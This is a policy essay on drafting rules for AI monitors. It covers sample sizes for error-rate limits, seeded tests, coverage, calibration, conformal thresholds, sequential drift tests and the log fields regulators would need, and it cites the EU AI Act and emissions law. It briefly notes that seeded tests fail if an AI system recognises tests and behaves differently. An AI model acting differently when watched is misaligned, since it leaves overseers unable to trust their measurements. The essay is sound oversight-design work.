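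The firm has to fix the number of cases before the test starts. If it adds cases after each miss until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. It also needs separate cases for tuning and testing. An insurer that lowered its monitor's threshold until it caught all 29 test cases would have shown only that the threshold fits those 29. *READY or Not* (2026), which examines how companies can qualify AI agents for use, selects thresholds on one set of cases, freezes them, and requires the lower 95% bound on reliability to reach the declared level on another set.

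The formulas also assume independent cases. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that 140 clean briefs put an upper limit of about 2.1% on the error rate, but calls this generous because the briefs came from only 20 packets of material. If briefs from the same packet always succeeded or failed together, the study would in effect have 20 cases, and the limit would be about 14%. A rule should therefore specify when related events, such as the 40 refusals caused by one faulty weather feed, count as one.

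### When harm is one event in 100,000

Suppose an AI assistant has 10 million interactions a month and helps somebody commit a serious crime in 100 of them. Its monitor catches 95 of those 100 and flags 1% of the harmless interactions, so both its error rates are much lower than those of the insurer's monitor.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 99,999 | 100,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,906 |
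| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the constraint on review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items needing review, L is the time each needs, and C is the reviewers' available time. At three minutes each, these alarms take about 5,000 hours a month, the work of more than 30 people. A team of five would have 27 seconds for each alarm. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that when promotions cut the hours patent examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. For rare harms, a 1% limit on false alarms is therefore far too loose. At 0.01%, the team would have about 1,100 alarms to review, and roughly one in 12 would be real.

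The misses are even harder to measure. Suppose the company draws 3,000 unflagged interactions at random and finds no harm in any of them. The upper 95% bound on the share of harmful interactions is then about 0.1%, or about 9,900 of the 9.9 million unflagged interactions. With only 95 harmful interactions caught, the sample can't rule out a miss rate of 99%. Even if the monitor had missed 1,000 harmful interactions, a sample of 3,000 would still contain none of them about 74% of the time.

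A larger sample hardly solves the problem. To show a miss rate of at most 10%, the company would have to rule out 11 or more misses, which means reviewing about 2.4 million unflagged interactions without finding a miss. Since five misses exist, the reviewers would probably find at least one, and the monitor would fail even though its true miss rate is 5%. Reviewers' mistakes also matter at this scale. If they wrongly mark one harmless interaction in 1,000 as a miss, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three false misses, which would again suggest 9,900 in total.

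No monitor, however good, could therefore satisfy a rule for rare harms that accepted only random samples of real traffic. Rules for these harms have to allow seeded tests, weighted sampling or both.

### Seeded tests and weighted sampling

In a seeded test, the company supplies the harmful cases itself, so it knows how many there are and doesn't have to search for rare misses. If the monitor flags all of 299 seeds, the company can claim a miss rate below 1%, but only for harms that resemble the seeds. Suppose the seeds resemble 80% of real harmful interactions and nobody knows how well the monitor detects the other 20%. The true miss rate could then be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 20%, or 20.8%.

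A rule therefore needs to address the choice of seeds as carefully as their number. Past incidents, upheld complaints and attacks by hired testers are reasonable sources. The people who build the monitor should not see the seeds in advance. The company also has to stop a seeded case before it leads to a real payment or letter. The result holds only if the AI system doesn't recognise the seeds as tests and behave differently.

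Seeded faults can test the human reviewers too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking the share that reviewers catch over time, and comparing how often they override the machine with how often it is wrong. A reviewer who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't really checking its decisions. If the monitor flags 95% of harmful cases and reviewers recognise 90% of those, together they stop 85.5%.

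Assumptions about reviewers can determine whether a system passes. When *READY or Not* lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points. Of 496 policies for deciding which cases a person reviews, 311 then sent every case to review, so the agent did none of the work alone. A firm should have to measure its reviewers' accuracy and use that figure in its claim.

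Weighted sampling uses real traffic but examines suspicious cases more often. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that simple random samples give unbiased but highly variable estimates when defects are rare. Ideally, the sample would contain mostly defective cases, but selecting them would require already knowing which they are. The paper instead divides the cases into groups and, within each group, gives those that look more likely to be errors a higher chance of selection.

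Suppose all five missed harms are among the 10,000 unflagged interactions that look most suspicious. The company reviews 2,000 of these, so each stands for five, and it can expect to find one missed harm, which gives a correct estimate of five. But if it also reviews 1,000 of the other 9.89 million interactions and finds nothing, the strict upper bound for that group is nearly 30,000 misses. The estimate of five depends on the belief that harmful interactions look suspicious.

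That belief is least safe when the suspicion score comes from the monitor itself, because the monitor gave a low score to everything it missed. A score from a different model, or from complaints and account history, would be a better guide. The company also has to record each case's chance of selection so that it can weight the case correctly. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI models understand people from long records of conversation, keeps a proportional sample of 1,227 messages apart from 373 messages found by a targeted search. It uses only the proportional sample to describe the traffic, because a rate calculated by simply pooling the two would describe neither the traffic nor the searched messages.

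A seeded test depends on real harm resembling the harm the company invented or collected, and weighted sampling depends on it resembling what the company already finds suspicious, so both can miss a new kind of harm. A rule can reduce this risk by requiring the company to add a small random sample and compare every real miss with the seeds. If real misses keep taking forms the seeds don't include, the company should not be allowed to rely on its seeded result until it changes the seeds.

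### Coverage is a separate number

An error rate measured on monitored traffic does not measure errors in unmonitored traffic. A firm should therefore report coverage, the share of relevant activity that passes through the monitor, separately from the miss rate. Suppose the insurer's monitor checks refusals from the website but not those from the telephone service, which produces 20% of all wrongful refusals. If the monitor misses 5% of the wrongful refusals on the website, it catches 0.8 × 95%, or 76%, of all wrongful refusals, so the overall miss rate is 24%.

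The calculation depends on the share of all harm that occurs in monitored traffic, which may differ from that traffic's share of the total volume. If the telephone service handled 20% of claims but produced half of the wrongful refusals, the overall miss rate would be 52.5%. The insurer can't learn how the harm is divided from the monitored refusals alone, so it has to sample the unmonitored ones too.

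AI developers face the same issue inside their own companies. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all training runs that used tools. It said it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and evaluations involving tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. In October, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed audits of current internal traffic as one way OpenAI evaluates the monitoring system. An auditor could check a claim of full coverage against a complete list of runs, but a system that covers every run could still have any miss rate.

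A drafter can deal with coverage by setting the error limit for the whole population. Harm in unwatched traffic then counts as missed, which gives the firm a reason to extend the monitor or keep the AI system out of places the monitor doesn't reach.

### Who should choose the limit

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want a public authority to set the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical test then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate and compares it with the limit. The advantage is that engineers no longer decide how much harm is acceptable through what looks like a technical choice of parameter. Levy and Perl also argue that no major AI framework specifies acceptable risk in numbers, although China's pass rates for generative AI services are a partial exception.

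Levy and Perl take aviation as their model, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 per operating hour. By the zero-failure formula, confirming that limit by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous operation. Aviation relies heavily on analysing the design and controlling how engineers develop the software, and AI has no equally mature process. Whoever sets a limit for AI monitors should therefore check how large a sample it requires. Levy and Perl's test measures failures under small random changes to the input and excludes deliberate attacks, so it wouldn't show how a monitor performs against fraudsters.

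Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, leave more to the firm. They developed automated checks for the EU AI Act, including one for the share of attacks that a system must withstand:

required rate = max(floor, declared baseline − tolerated decline).

The firm declares its baseline and the decline it will tolerate, while the floor comes from a published benchmark or a harmonised standard once one is available. For a monitor with a declared catch rate of 95%, a tolerated decline of three points and a floor of 85%, the formula requires a catch rate of 92%. With the same tolerated decline and floor, a firm that declared 86% would only have to reach 85%. A firm therefore benefits from declaring a lower baseline, and only the floor limits how far it can reduce its requirement. The draft European standard leaves the numbers to providers, so somebody still has to choose the floor.

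A body that answers to the people who may be harmed should decide how much harm is acceptable. That favours the division suggested earlier for wrongful refusals, in which a regulator sets the figure under a statute and a standard covers only how to sample and judge cases. The regulator should hear from firms and customers before setting the figure, and a firm can still promise a stricter limit.

### Limits by severity and by group

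A single limit treats the refusal of a €50 claim like the refusal of a €5,000 one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when human review is worth its cost. If q is the probability that the AI system's output is correct, c the cost of review, L the loss from an error and r the probability that an error remains after review, then review reduces the expected loss when

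q < 1 − r − c/L.

Suppose review costs €5 and leaves an error 2% of the time. For a possible loss of €100, a handler should review any decision with more than a 7% chance of being wrong. The threshold falls to 2.1% for a possible loss of €5,000, and review is never worthwhile for a possible loss of €5.

The result depends on whose loss goes into the formula. A wrongful refusal saves the insurer money unless the customer complains, so an insurer that counted only its own losses might review almost no refusals. A rule that uses this reasoning has to define L to include the customer's loss.

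Stricter limits for severe harms need more evidence, but severe harms are usually rarer. Lowering the limit from 10% to 2% raises the minimum test from 29 harmful cases to 149. Most firms can probably gather enough data to support only two or three severity bands, using seeded tests for the highest band.

An average miss rate can also hide a group of people whom the monitor serves badly. If 90% of wrongful refusals concern claims written in German and the monitor misses 7% of those, it could miss 37% of the wrongful refusals in other languages and still have an overall miss rate of 10%. Separate limits for each group would reveal this, but each group would need its own sample. With ten groups and independent tests, a good monitor that passes each test 95% of the time would pass all ten only about 60% of the time. After a first failure, the rule could require a larger sample for that group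 instead of imposing a penalty.

A related problem is that some differences between groups will appear by chance. Paul and Nandy test eight features of an AI system's answers for differences by characteristics such as age or income. They use the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test to keep the overall chance of a false finding within the declared level. A regulator comparing miss rates between groups should do something similar before accusing a firm of unequal treatment.

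### Deriving the amount of human review

Rules on human oversight often leave open how much a person has to check. Paul and Nandy propose three arrangements: a person approves irreversible actions in advance, reviews reversible, moderately risky ones within a deadline, and reviews a sample of the rest. The sample must be large enough to detect a stated deviation in quality at a stated confidence level. One company in their study ran a financial advice chatbot that gave 12,000 answers a day, of which staff reviewed 50, or 0.4%. That was far below the calculated rate needed to detect a 5% deviation with 95% confidence.

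A drafter could use this idea, but "detect a 5% deviation" has at least three meanings:

| Meaning | Answers to review |
|---|---|
| See at least one bad answer if 5% are bad | 59 |
| Distinguish a rise from 3% bad answers to 8%, with a 5% chance of either error | About 230 |
| Estimate the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, whatever it is | About 370 |

Fifty answers are only slightly too few under the first meaning, so Paul and Nandy's verdict fits the other two better. The first meaning is also of little use for a chatbot that normally gives some bad answers, because seeing one would be expected.

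Under any of these meanings, the required sample size hardly depends on the volume of traffic once that volume is large. Fifty-nine randomly chosen answers give the same assurance about 12 million answers as about 12,000. If a rule instead required review of 1% of traffic, the assistant with 10 million interactions a month would need 100,000 reviews a month. A small insurer with 2,000 claims would need only 20, and if 5% of its decisions were wrong, a sample of that size would miss all the wrong ones more than a third of the time.

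## Keeping a monitor calibrated without naming the method

A sample of the right size shows how well a monitor worked in one quarter. To keep relying on that result, the insurer has to notice when it no longer holds and then correct the monitor. A drafter might write "the insurer shall keep its monitor calibrated", but this could require either that the monitor's scores match the real risk or that the insurer regularly tests the whole monitor on cases with known answers. A monitor can meet either requirement and fail the other.

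### Scores that mean what they say

The usual check on whether scores match the real risk sorts decisions into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its decisions that were wrong. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of decisions in each bin:

Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share of wrong decisions in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of decisions in the bin and N is the total.

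If a rule limited calibration error to five percentage points, the monitor from the invented month might pass. It raised 640 alarms, all with scores of at least 0.80, but only 23% of the flagged decisions were wrong. If those scores averaged 0.88, they overstated the risk by about 65 points. But when harm is rare, the average error mostly reflects decisions that raised no alarm. Alarms made up only 6.4% of all decisions here, so if the low scores were accurate, the calibration error would be about four points.

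Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose 90 of 100 decisions scored at 0.70 are wrong, and 70 of 100 decisions scored at 0.90 are wrong. In a bin that holds all 200, the average score is 0.80 and 80% of the decisions are wrong, so the measured error is zero even though the higher score goes with the lower risk. Narrower bins would reveal the problem, but they contain fewer cases and more noise. In a bin of ten decisions with a true risk of 80%, chance alone moves the observed share by about ten points on average. A firm can therefore report a lower error by using wider bins.

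Even a true calibration error of zero may not show that a monitor is useful. In the invented month, 2% of all decisions were wrong, so a monitor that gave every decision a score of 0.02 would have been perfectly calibrated but unable to tell wrong decisions from right ones.

Another measure avoids bins. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, uses it for models that predict whether borrowers will repay their mortgages early. It fits the equation

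log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the score,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Accurate scores give an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A negative intercept means that the scores generally overstate the risk. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme: with a = 0 and b = 0.5, a score of 0.80 corresponds to a true risk of 67%, and a score of 0.20 to one of 33%.

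Errors in the intercept and the slope need different repairs. When interest rates fall, more borrowers refinance, and a model may predict too few early repayments while still ranking the borrowers correctly. Xu tested this on US mortgage data, with a test period starting in January 2016. By January 2018, the intercept check had raised an alarm for both a model retrained every year and one left unchanged since 2015. There was not enough evidence that either model's slope had fallen below the permitted minimum, so a bank could have corrected the general level of the scores without rebuilding either model. A more sensitive check for any change in slope signaled a decline in the unchanged model in April 2018.

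Xu also found that much of the movement on a monitoring dashboard may not reflect a change in the model. Xu's simulation of outcomes with a fixed slope reproduced 70% to 78% of the monthly variance in how well the retrained model ranked loans.

A rule needs calibrated scores only where someone uses them as probabilities, for example to work out which decisions justify the cost of human review. Whether the insurer meets limits on misses and false alarms depends on the alarms themselves. The rule should therefore require the insurer to run cases with known answers through the complete system, including the current threshold and the handlers who receive the alarms. Checking the scores alone would miss problems such as alarms going to an unread mailbox.

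### One way to meet a false-alarm limit

Suppose the rule limits the false-alarm rate to 1%. A firm could meet the limit by conformal thresholding, which uses the ranking of the scores and doesn't require them to be accurate probabilities. The firm collects n harmless cases that it did not use to build the monitor, scores them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. It then raises an alarm for any new case that scores above the

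⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score,

where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 999 and α = 1%, the calculation is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. The threshold is the 990th smallest score, which leaves nine calibration scores above it.

The method works because a new harmless case is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It causes an alarm only if it lands in the top ten, which happens with probability 1%. Ties can only make alarms rarer. For a 1% limit, the firm needs at least 99 harmless cases, because with fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores.

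The 1% is an average over all the calibration samples the firm might have drawn. With any one sample of 999, there is a 46% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 1%, and about a 5% chance that it is above 1.6%. If the rule requires 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%, the firm has to use the 995th smallest score instead.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared conformal and ordinary thresholds for AI models flagging phishing and spam in about 40,000 emails. With an ordinary threshold tuned for 1% false alarms, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, flagged 4% of legitimate emails. Two standard methods of calibrating the scores did not change this result, because the model used only 11 different scores and rescaling them left the same emails above the threshold. The conformal threshold reduced false alarms to 0.8%, but it also reduced the share of unwanted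 emails caught from 93.8% to 87.5%.

The older GPT-4o did much worse. Its false-alarm rate was only 0.1%, but it caught 56.4% of unwanted emails. Bista and colleagues would reject it for this task. Averaging three runs produced a wider range of scores and raised the share caught to 73.2%.

The GPT-4o result is a good reason not to write conformal thresholding into law. The method guarantees nothing about misses, so a firm could apply it perfectly and still miss 44% of harmful cases. Such a monitor would fail under a rule that limits both misses and false alarms, regardless of how the firm had set the threshold.

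### How drift breaks the guarantee

Conformal thresholding assumes that the calibration cases and new harmless cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from an unchanging stream of claims satisfy this assumption. But if the insurer introduces a policy with longer wording, and the monitor gives higher scores to decisions under it even when they are right, more than 1% of right decisions may trigger an alarm.

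Bista and colleagues measured an effect of this kind when they calibrated a small language model on legitimate emails from one archive and tested it on another. The false-alarm rate was 2.1%, against a target of 1%. In theory the rate can exceed its target by no more than the statistical distance between the old and new harmless cases, but a firm rarely knows that distance.

Drift can also make a limit too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026), a paper on controlling the costs of AI agents, set a conformal limit using short conversations and applied it to long ones. The limit should have covered 90% of cases but covered 98.8%, so the system rejected work needlessly. Continually adjusting the limit as new results came in brought coverage back to 90.0%.

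Continual adjustment depends on finding out quickly which decisions were right, and it can hide a growing problem. If right decisions start to receive higher scores, an automatic system will raise the threshold to keep false alarms at 1%, and more wrong decisions may then pass below it. A firm that adjusts its threshold automatically should have to record every change and keep measuring its miss rate.

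### Frequent checks and false findings

A firm that keeps testing its monitor will eventually get a bad result by chance. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false finding and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false finding in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. The quarterly duty on wrongful refusals has a similar problem. A monitor with half the permitted miss rate passes the 300-case test about 95% of the time, so over three years it also has a 46% chance of failing at least once.

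The insurer could make each monthly check stricter, with a 0.42% chance of a false finding instead of 5%. That would keep the yearly chance below 5%, but the checks would miss more real problems, and the insurer would have to decide in advance how many checks to run.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) offered a better solution, and much of the later work builds on it. Their test raises an alarm when a lower bound on a model's current error exceeds an upper bound on its original error by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bounds form a confidence sequence, so they all hold at all times simultaneously. A firm can therefore check the result after every case without raising the chance of a false alarm.

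The tolerance lets the test ignore drift that does little damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and found that only one, moving the digit within the image, consistently reduced a model's accuracy by more than the tolerance.

Later methods often use e-values, which measure evidence like winnings from a series of bets. In the version that Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe, the tester starts with one unit of money and bets that the error rate is above its limit. After t cases the tester has

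M_t = Π (1 + λ_i (z_i − ε)), multiplied over cases i = 1 to t.

For the insurer, the cases are wrongful refusals, z_i is 1 if the monitor missed case i and 0 if it caught it, and ε is the permitted miss rate. The stake λ_i must be fixed before the result of case i is known. As long as the monitor's miss rate stays within ε, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. At the 5% level, the alarm goes off when the money reaches 20.

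With a limit of 10% and a stake of 2, each catch multiplies the money by 0.8 and each miss multiplies it by 2.8. If the true miss rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. Five misses in 20 cases bring the total to about 6, which is too low to raise an alarm. Ten misses in 40 cases bring it to about 37, well past the threshold. If the true miss rate is 25%, raising the alarm would take about 40 wrongful refusals on average.

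The method reacts slowly when a monitor fails after a long good period. If the monitor missed only five of the first 100 wrongful refusals, the total would be about one ten-millionth. If the miss rate then rose to 25%, the insurer would need more than 200 further cases for the total to reach 20. Starting a new test every month shortens the delay but weakens the guarantee. At the 5% level, Xu's version of this approach guarantees an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm, whereas a single test guarantees at most a 5% chance of ever raising one. A rule that requires "5% false findings" should therefore specify which guarantee applies.

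The absence of an alarm doesn't prove compliance either, because the insurer may have too little data. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes control of false alarms from an upper limit on risk. The upper limit may trigger a fallback for a safe system merely because the limit is imprecise. A drafter can use both. The quarterly duty requires the insurer to prove that its miss rate is at most 10%. Between quarters, a sequential test could give early warning, and an alarm would lead to recalibration rather than a penalty.

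*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that issues a warning whenever a specified condition becomes true, such as a rate over the last minute exceeding 10%. Because such a condition compares the observed rate directly with the limit, a few unlucky cases can trigger a warning. The tool can reduce this problem by blending small samples with an earlier estimate, but this does not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate.

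### When true answers come late

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for true answers the "blind period". During this period, a firm can watch for indirect signs, such as a change in the inputs or the distribution of scores. Solozobov simulated waits of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 payment transactions. A combination of such signs detected every simulated change in the inputs but missed cases where the same inputs began to lead to different outcomes.

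That could easily happen to the claims agent. Suppose a court rules that policies covering power cuts must also cover planned ones. The claims look the same as before, but many refusals that were right last month are now wrong, and no statistic based only on the inputs could reveal the errors.

Labels from an AI judge can improve an estimate based on a small number of true answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses machine labels for most cases and corrects their average with cases that people have decided. Suppose an AI judge finds misses in 12% of 1,500 cases. In a separate random sample of 100, the judge finds ten misses and the handlers find 16. The judge's figure is then about six percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 18%.

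The correction removes the judge's average bias, but a poor judge still leaves a lot of uncertainty. In a test on a question-answering model, Zhang and colleagues had one true answer and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. The model's average error passed the permitted level at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when they used the true answers alone. With the strongest AI judge they tried, the alarm came at about step 450, which is a useful gain but still a long delay.

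A drafter could therefore require people to decide a minimum number of randomly chosen cases each month, and let the firm add AI judges or indirect signs. Without any true answers, these additional methods depend on assumptions about the model or the judge that are hard to verify. The rule should also require the firm to report how long true answers usually take to arrive, since a low miss rate for last month means little if most customers appeal after three months.

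### Precedents from emissions and medical devices

Environmental law already sets standards for measurement without naming an instrument. Annex V of the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive (2010/75/EU) covers large combustion plants, such as power stations. At the level of the emission limit, the 95% confidence interval of a single measurement may not exceed 10% of the limit for carbon monoxide, 20% for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, or 30% for dust. An operator can choose any instrument that is precise enough, but its calibration must follow European standards where they exist, and the operator must compare it with a reference method at least once a year.

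Under the Directive, the operator subtracts the confidence interval from the reading before anyone judges compliance, so measurement uncertainty counts in the operator's favour. If the limit for sulphur dioxide is 200 milligrams per cubic metre, a reading of 230 can be corrected to 190 and comply. A 2024 amendment adds that the correction may not exceed the uncertainty of the measuring method, so an operator with a precise instrument can't claim the allowance for a less precise one.

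The duty on wrongful refusals puts the burden of uncertainty on the insurer, because the upper confidence bound on its rate of wrongful refusals has to meet the limit. That is reasonable where a firm can reduce the uncertainty by reviewing more cases. For rare harms, where extra cases are expensive or don't exist, a legislature might prefer to share the burden.

US emissions rules normally require power plants to install continuous emission monitoring systems, but under Subpart E of 40 CFR Part 75, an operator can apply to use an alternative that matches the standard system in precision, reliability, accessibility and timeliness. The operator runs the alternative beside a certified system or a reference method and compares the hourly readings. The alternative's readings must not vary significantly more than the comparison readings, and the correlation between the two must be at least 0.8.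 The operator must also test for systematic bias, and the alternative must be able to supply valid readings for at least 95% of operating hours over a year.

An equivalency clause for AI monitors could use the same side-by-side test. The operating-hours requirement is also worth copying, because downtime reduces a monitor's coverage and tests on known cases don't measure downtime.

Article 88 of the EU Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) leaves more choices to the manufacturer. It requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of certain incidents, mainly non-serious ones and expected side effects that could change the balance of benefits and risks. Manufacturers measure the increase against the level they foresaw. They choose the statistical method and the observation period, and must set out both in their post-market surveillance plan.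 Authorities can make their own assessment of the reports and order the manufacturer to act.

This freedom can change who has to report. Suppose two manufacturers each expect ten incidents a year and each record 17. If incidents occur independently and the underlying rate hasn't changed, the chance of recording 17 or more is about 2.7%. A manufacturer that tests at the 5% level has to report the increase, while one that tests at the 1% level does not. A legislature that borrows this idea for AI monitors should set the significance level and the longest permitted observation period itself. It should also work from the current consolidated texts, because all three laws have changed since they were adopted.

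### When a firm has to recalibrate

Practitioners haven't agreed how often to check a deployed system. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether to check on a schedule or in response to particular events, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another complained that people ignore uncertainty in the monitoring results. Rao and colleagues list what should trigger a new evaluation, and when evaluations may stop, as open questions. With so little agreement, a rule is safer if it combines several triggers. The periods and percentages below are illustrative.

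| Trigger | Possible wording for the claims agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | At least once every 12 months | May come long after a sudden change |
| Model update | Before a new version of the agent or the monitor, or new instructions for either, goes into use | The supplier may change a model without notice |
| Change of users | When a new product, region or language reaches 10% of claims | The insurer has to keep track of its mix of claims |
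| Failed check | Within 30 days of a failed quarterly test or a sequential alarm | Depends on a supply of true answers |

Recalibrating after model updates matters most for AI systems, because small changes can move many scores at once. When a model or its instructions change, Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new version, scoring a fresh set of harmless cases and setting a new threshold before putting it into use. An insurer that rents its model should have a contract requiring the supplier to announce updates. It could also run the same 100 reference cases every day, since a sudden shift in their scores would suggest an unannounced change.

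A rule must also specify what happens until recalibration is complete. After a planned update, the insurer can keep the old version running. If a check fails, there may be no good version to return to, so handlers might have to approve every refusal in the meantime.

Recalibration can't fix every monitor. In the first example, neither the 0.80 threshold nor the 0.60 threshold keeps both misses to 10% and false alarms to 5%, so an insurer that has to meet both limits would need a better monitor.

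## Specifying logs from which the error rates can be recomputed

A regulator who receives a quarterly report of an 8% miss rate can't tell from the figure how well the insurer measured it, or whether the insurer measured it at all. A logging duty should let the regulator find out. It is adequate if a competent outsider can recompute the declared error rates and their confidence bounds from the firm's records alone. A duty to "keep appropriate logs" or to log every alarm doesn't guarantee this.

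### Why a log of alarms is not enough

Suppose the insurer keeps a record of each alarm and what the handler found, and nothing else. For the invented month described at the beginning, the log would contain 640 alarms, of which handlers found 150 to be correct. Exactly the same log could come from very different months:

| | All decisions | Wrong decisions without an alarm | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
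|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original month | 10,000 | 50 | 25% | 5% |
| A month with more missed errors | 10,000 | 450 | 75% | 5.2% |
| A month with fewer decisions | 2,000 | 50 | 25% | 27% |

A count of all decisions would almost be enough to recompute the false-alarm rate, because most decisions are harmless when errors are rare. It wouldn't help with the miss rate, for which the log also has to cover the reviews of unflagged decisions and show how the insurer chose which ones to review.

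### The minimum record

Suppose handlers decide all 640 flagged cases afresh, along with a random 936 of the 9,360 unflagged ones, and find five misses among the 936. Each unflagged case had a 10% chance of selection, so each miss stands for ten. If π_i is the probability that the insurer selected case i for review, the estimated miss rate is

(Σ 1/π_i over wrong decisions without an alarm) / (Σ 1/π_i over all wrong decisions found).

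This gives 50 / (50 + 150), or 25%. An outsider without the selection probabilities might divide 5 by 155 and get 3%. The same records also give the confidence bound. Five misses in 936 cases mean, with 95% confidence, at most about 105 misses among all the unflagged decisions, so the true miss rate could be as high as 41%.

These calculations and the checks on calibration and drift require nine log fields. The table shows them for the refusal in the first example, in which the weather station had lost power.

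| Field | Entry | What an outsider cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March, 10:42:07 UTC | Assign the case to a quarter, or tell whether the alarm came before the letter |
| System version | Claims agent 4.2 | Separate errors before and after an update |
| Monitor version | Monitor 2.0 | Tell whether a result applies to the monitor now in use |
| Threshold | 0.80 | Check whether the monitor should have raised an alarm |
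| Score | 0.83 | Check calibration, or estimate the error rates at another threshold |
| Decision | Agent proposed refusal, monitor raised alarm | Count refusals, alarms and misses |
| Sampling probability | 1, because handlers review every alarm | Weight the reviewed cases correctly |
| Later finding | Refusal was wrong | Calculate either error rate |
| Response | Handler stopped the refusal and paid the claim | Count the errors that reached customers despite an alarm |

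A case number has to join these entries, because the finding may arrive months after the score.

Recording whether an alarm was raised, along with the score and the threshold, makes it possible to check that the alarm system worked. The score and the threshold together determine whether there should be an alarm, so if 30 cases have scores above the threshold and no alarm, the alarm system has failed even though the scoring worked.

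The version fields matter most when a component changes during a quarter. Suppose the old monitor missed 8 of 160 wrongful refusals in the first two months and its replacement missed 24 of 80 in the third. The miss rate for the whole quarter is 13%, but the monitor now in use misses 30%.

The "later finding" field needs a separate value for cases that reviewers couldn't decide. If they had left 36 of the 936 sampled cases undecided, the estimated miss rate could be from 25% if all 36 decisions were right to 73% if all were wrong. A blank entry would let the insurer report the lower figure without mentioning the undecided cases.

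Without the response field, the log would not show the handlers' mistakes. If they dismissed 30 of the 150 correct alarms, 40% of the wrong decisions would reach customers, even though the monitor's miss rate would still be 25%.

An outsider also has to check for decisions that never entered the log, for example by comparing the number of logged refusals with the number of refusal letters in the insurer's accounts. At one kilobyte per case, the nine fields would take up only about ten megabytes a month for 10,000 decisions. The finding takes the most work because it needs a handler's time, but only reviewed cases require one.

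### Article 12 and its one fixed list

The EU AI Act leaves most of the log specification open. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime, though that wording predates the July 2026 amendment and may have changed. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, facilitate post-market monitoring, and help deployers monitor the system's operation. For most systems, the Article doesn't list any events or fields to record.

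A supervisor who wants error rates could rely on the second purpose. Article 72 requires data that allow the provider to evaluate continuous compliance, so scores, thresholds and alarms are arguably relevant events. But two of the nine fields, the sampling probability and the later finding, would probably still be missing, because an AI system doesn't generate them automatically. People produce them in a later review, often at the deployer. If the insurer bought its monitor from another supplier, the monitor's scores might not be in the AI system's log either.

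The Article has a fixed list only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. At a minimum, these logs must contain:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

This exception probably exists because the systems all do the same job and could cause serious harm. The legislature could foresee that, after a wrongful arrest, an investigator would ask whether the police were allowed to use the system at that time, whose faces were in the database, which image produced the match and who confirmed it. Recording who confirmed the match also supports another rule in the Act, which generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Other high-risk systems are too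 varied for such a specific list.

The list works well for investigating a single match, but error rates can't be recomputed from it because it is essentially a log of alarms. Suppose a camera produces 40 matches in a day and the people checking them reject 30. If 50,000 people walked past, the false-alarm rate is about 0.06%. If only 5,000 did, it is about 0.6%. The required log includes neither the number of passers-by nor the wanted people whom the system failed to recognise.

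A count of the faces scanned would be enough for the false-alarm rate. This would be better than storing every face, which would create a record of where thousands of innocent people had been. For the miss rate, the police could use seeded tests, in which volunteers whose photographs are in a test database walk past the camera.

### What the two draft standards add

Two standards are meant to fill in the detail. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical foundation, and the European standard, EN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act and can give those who follow it a presumption of conformity.

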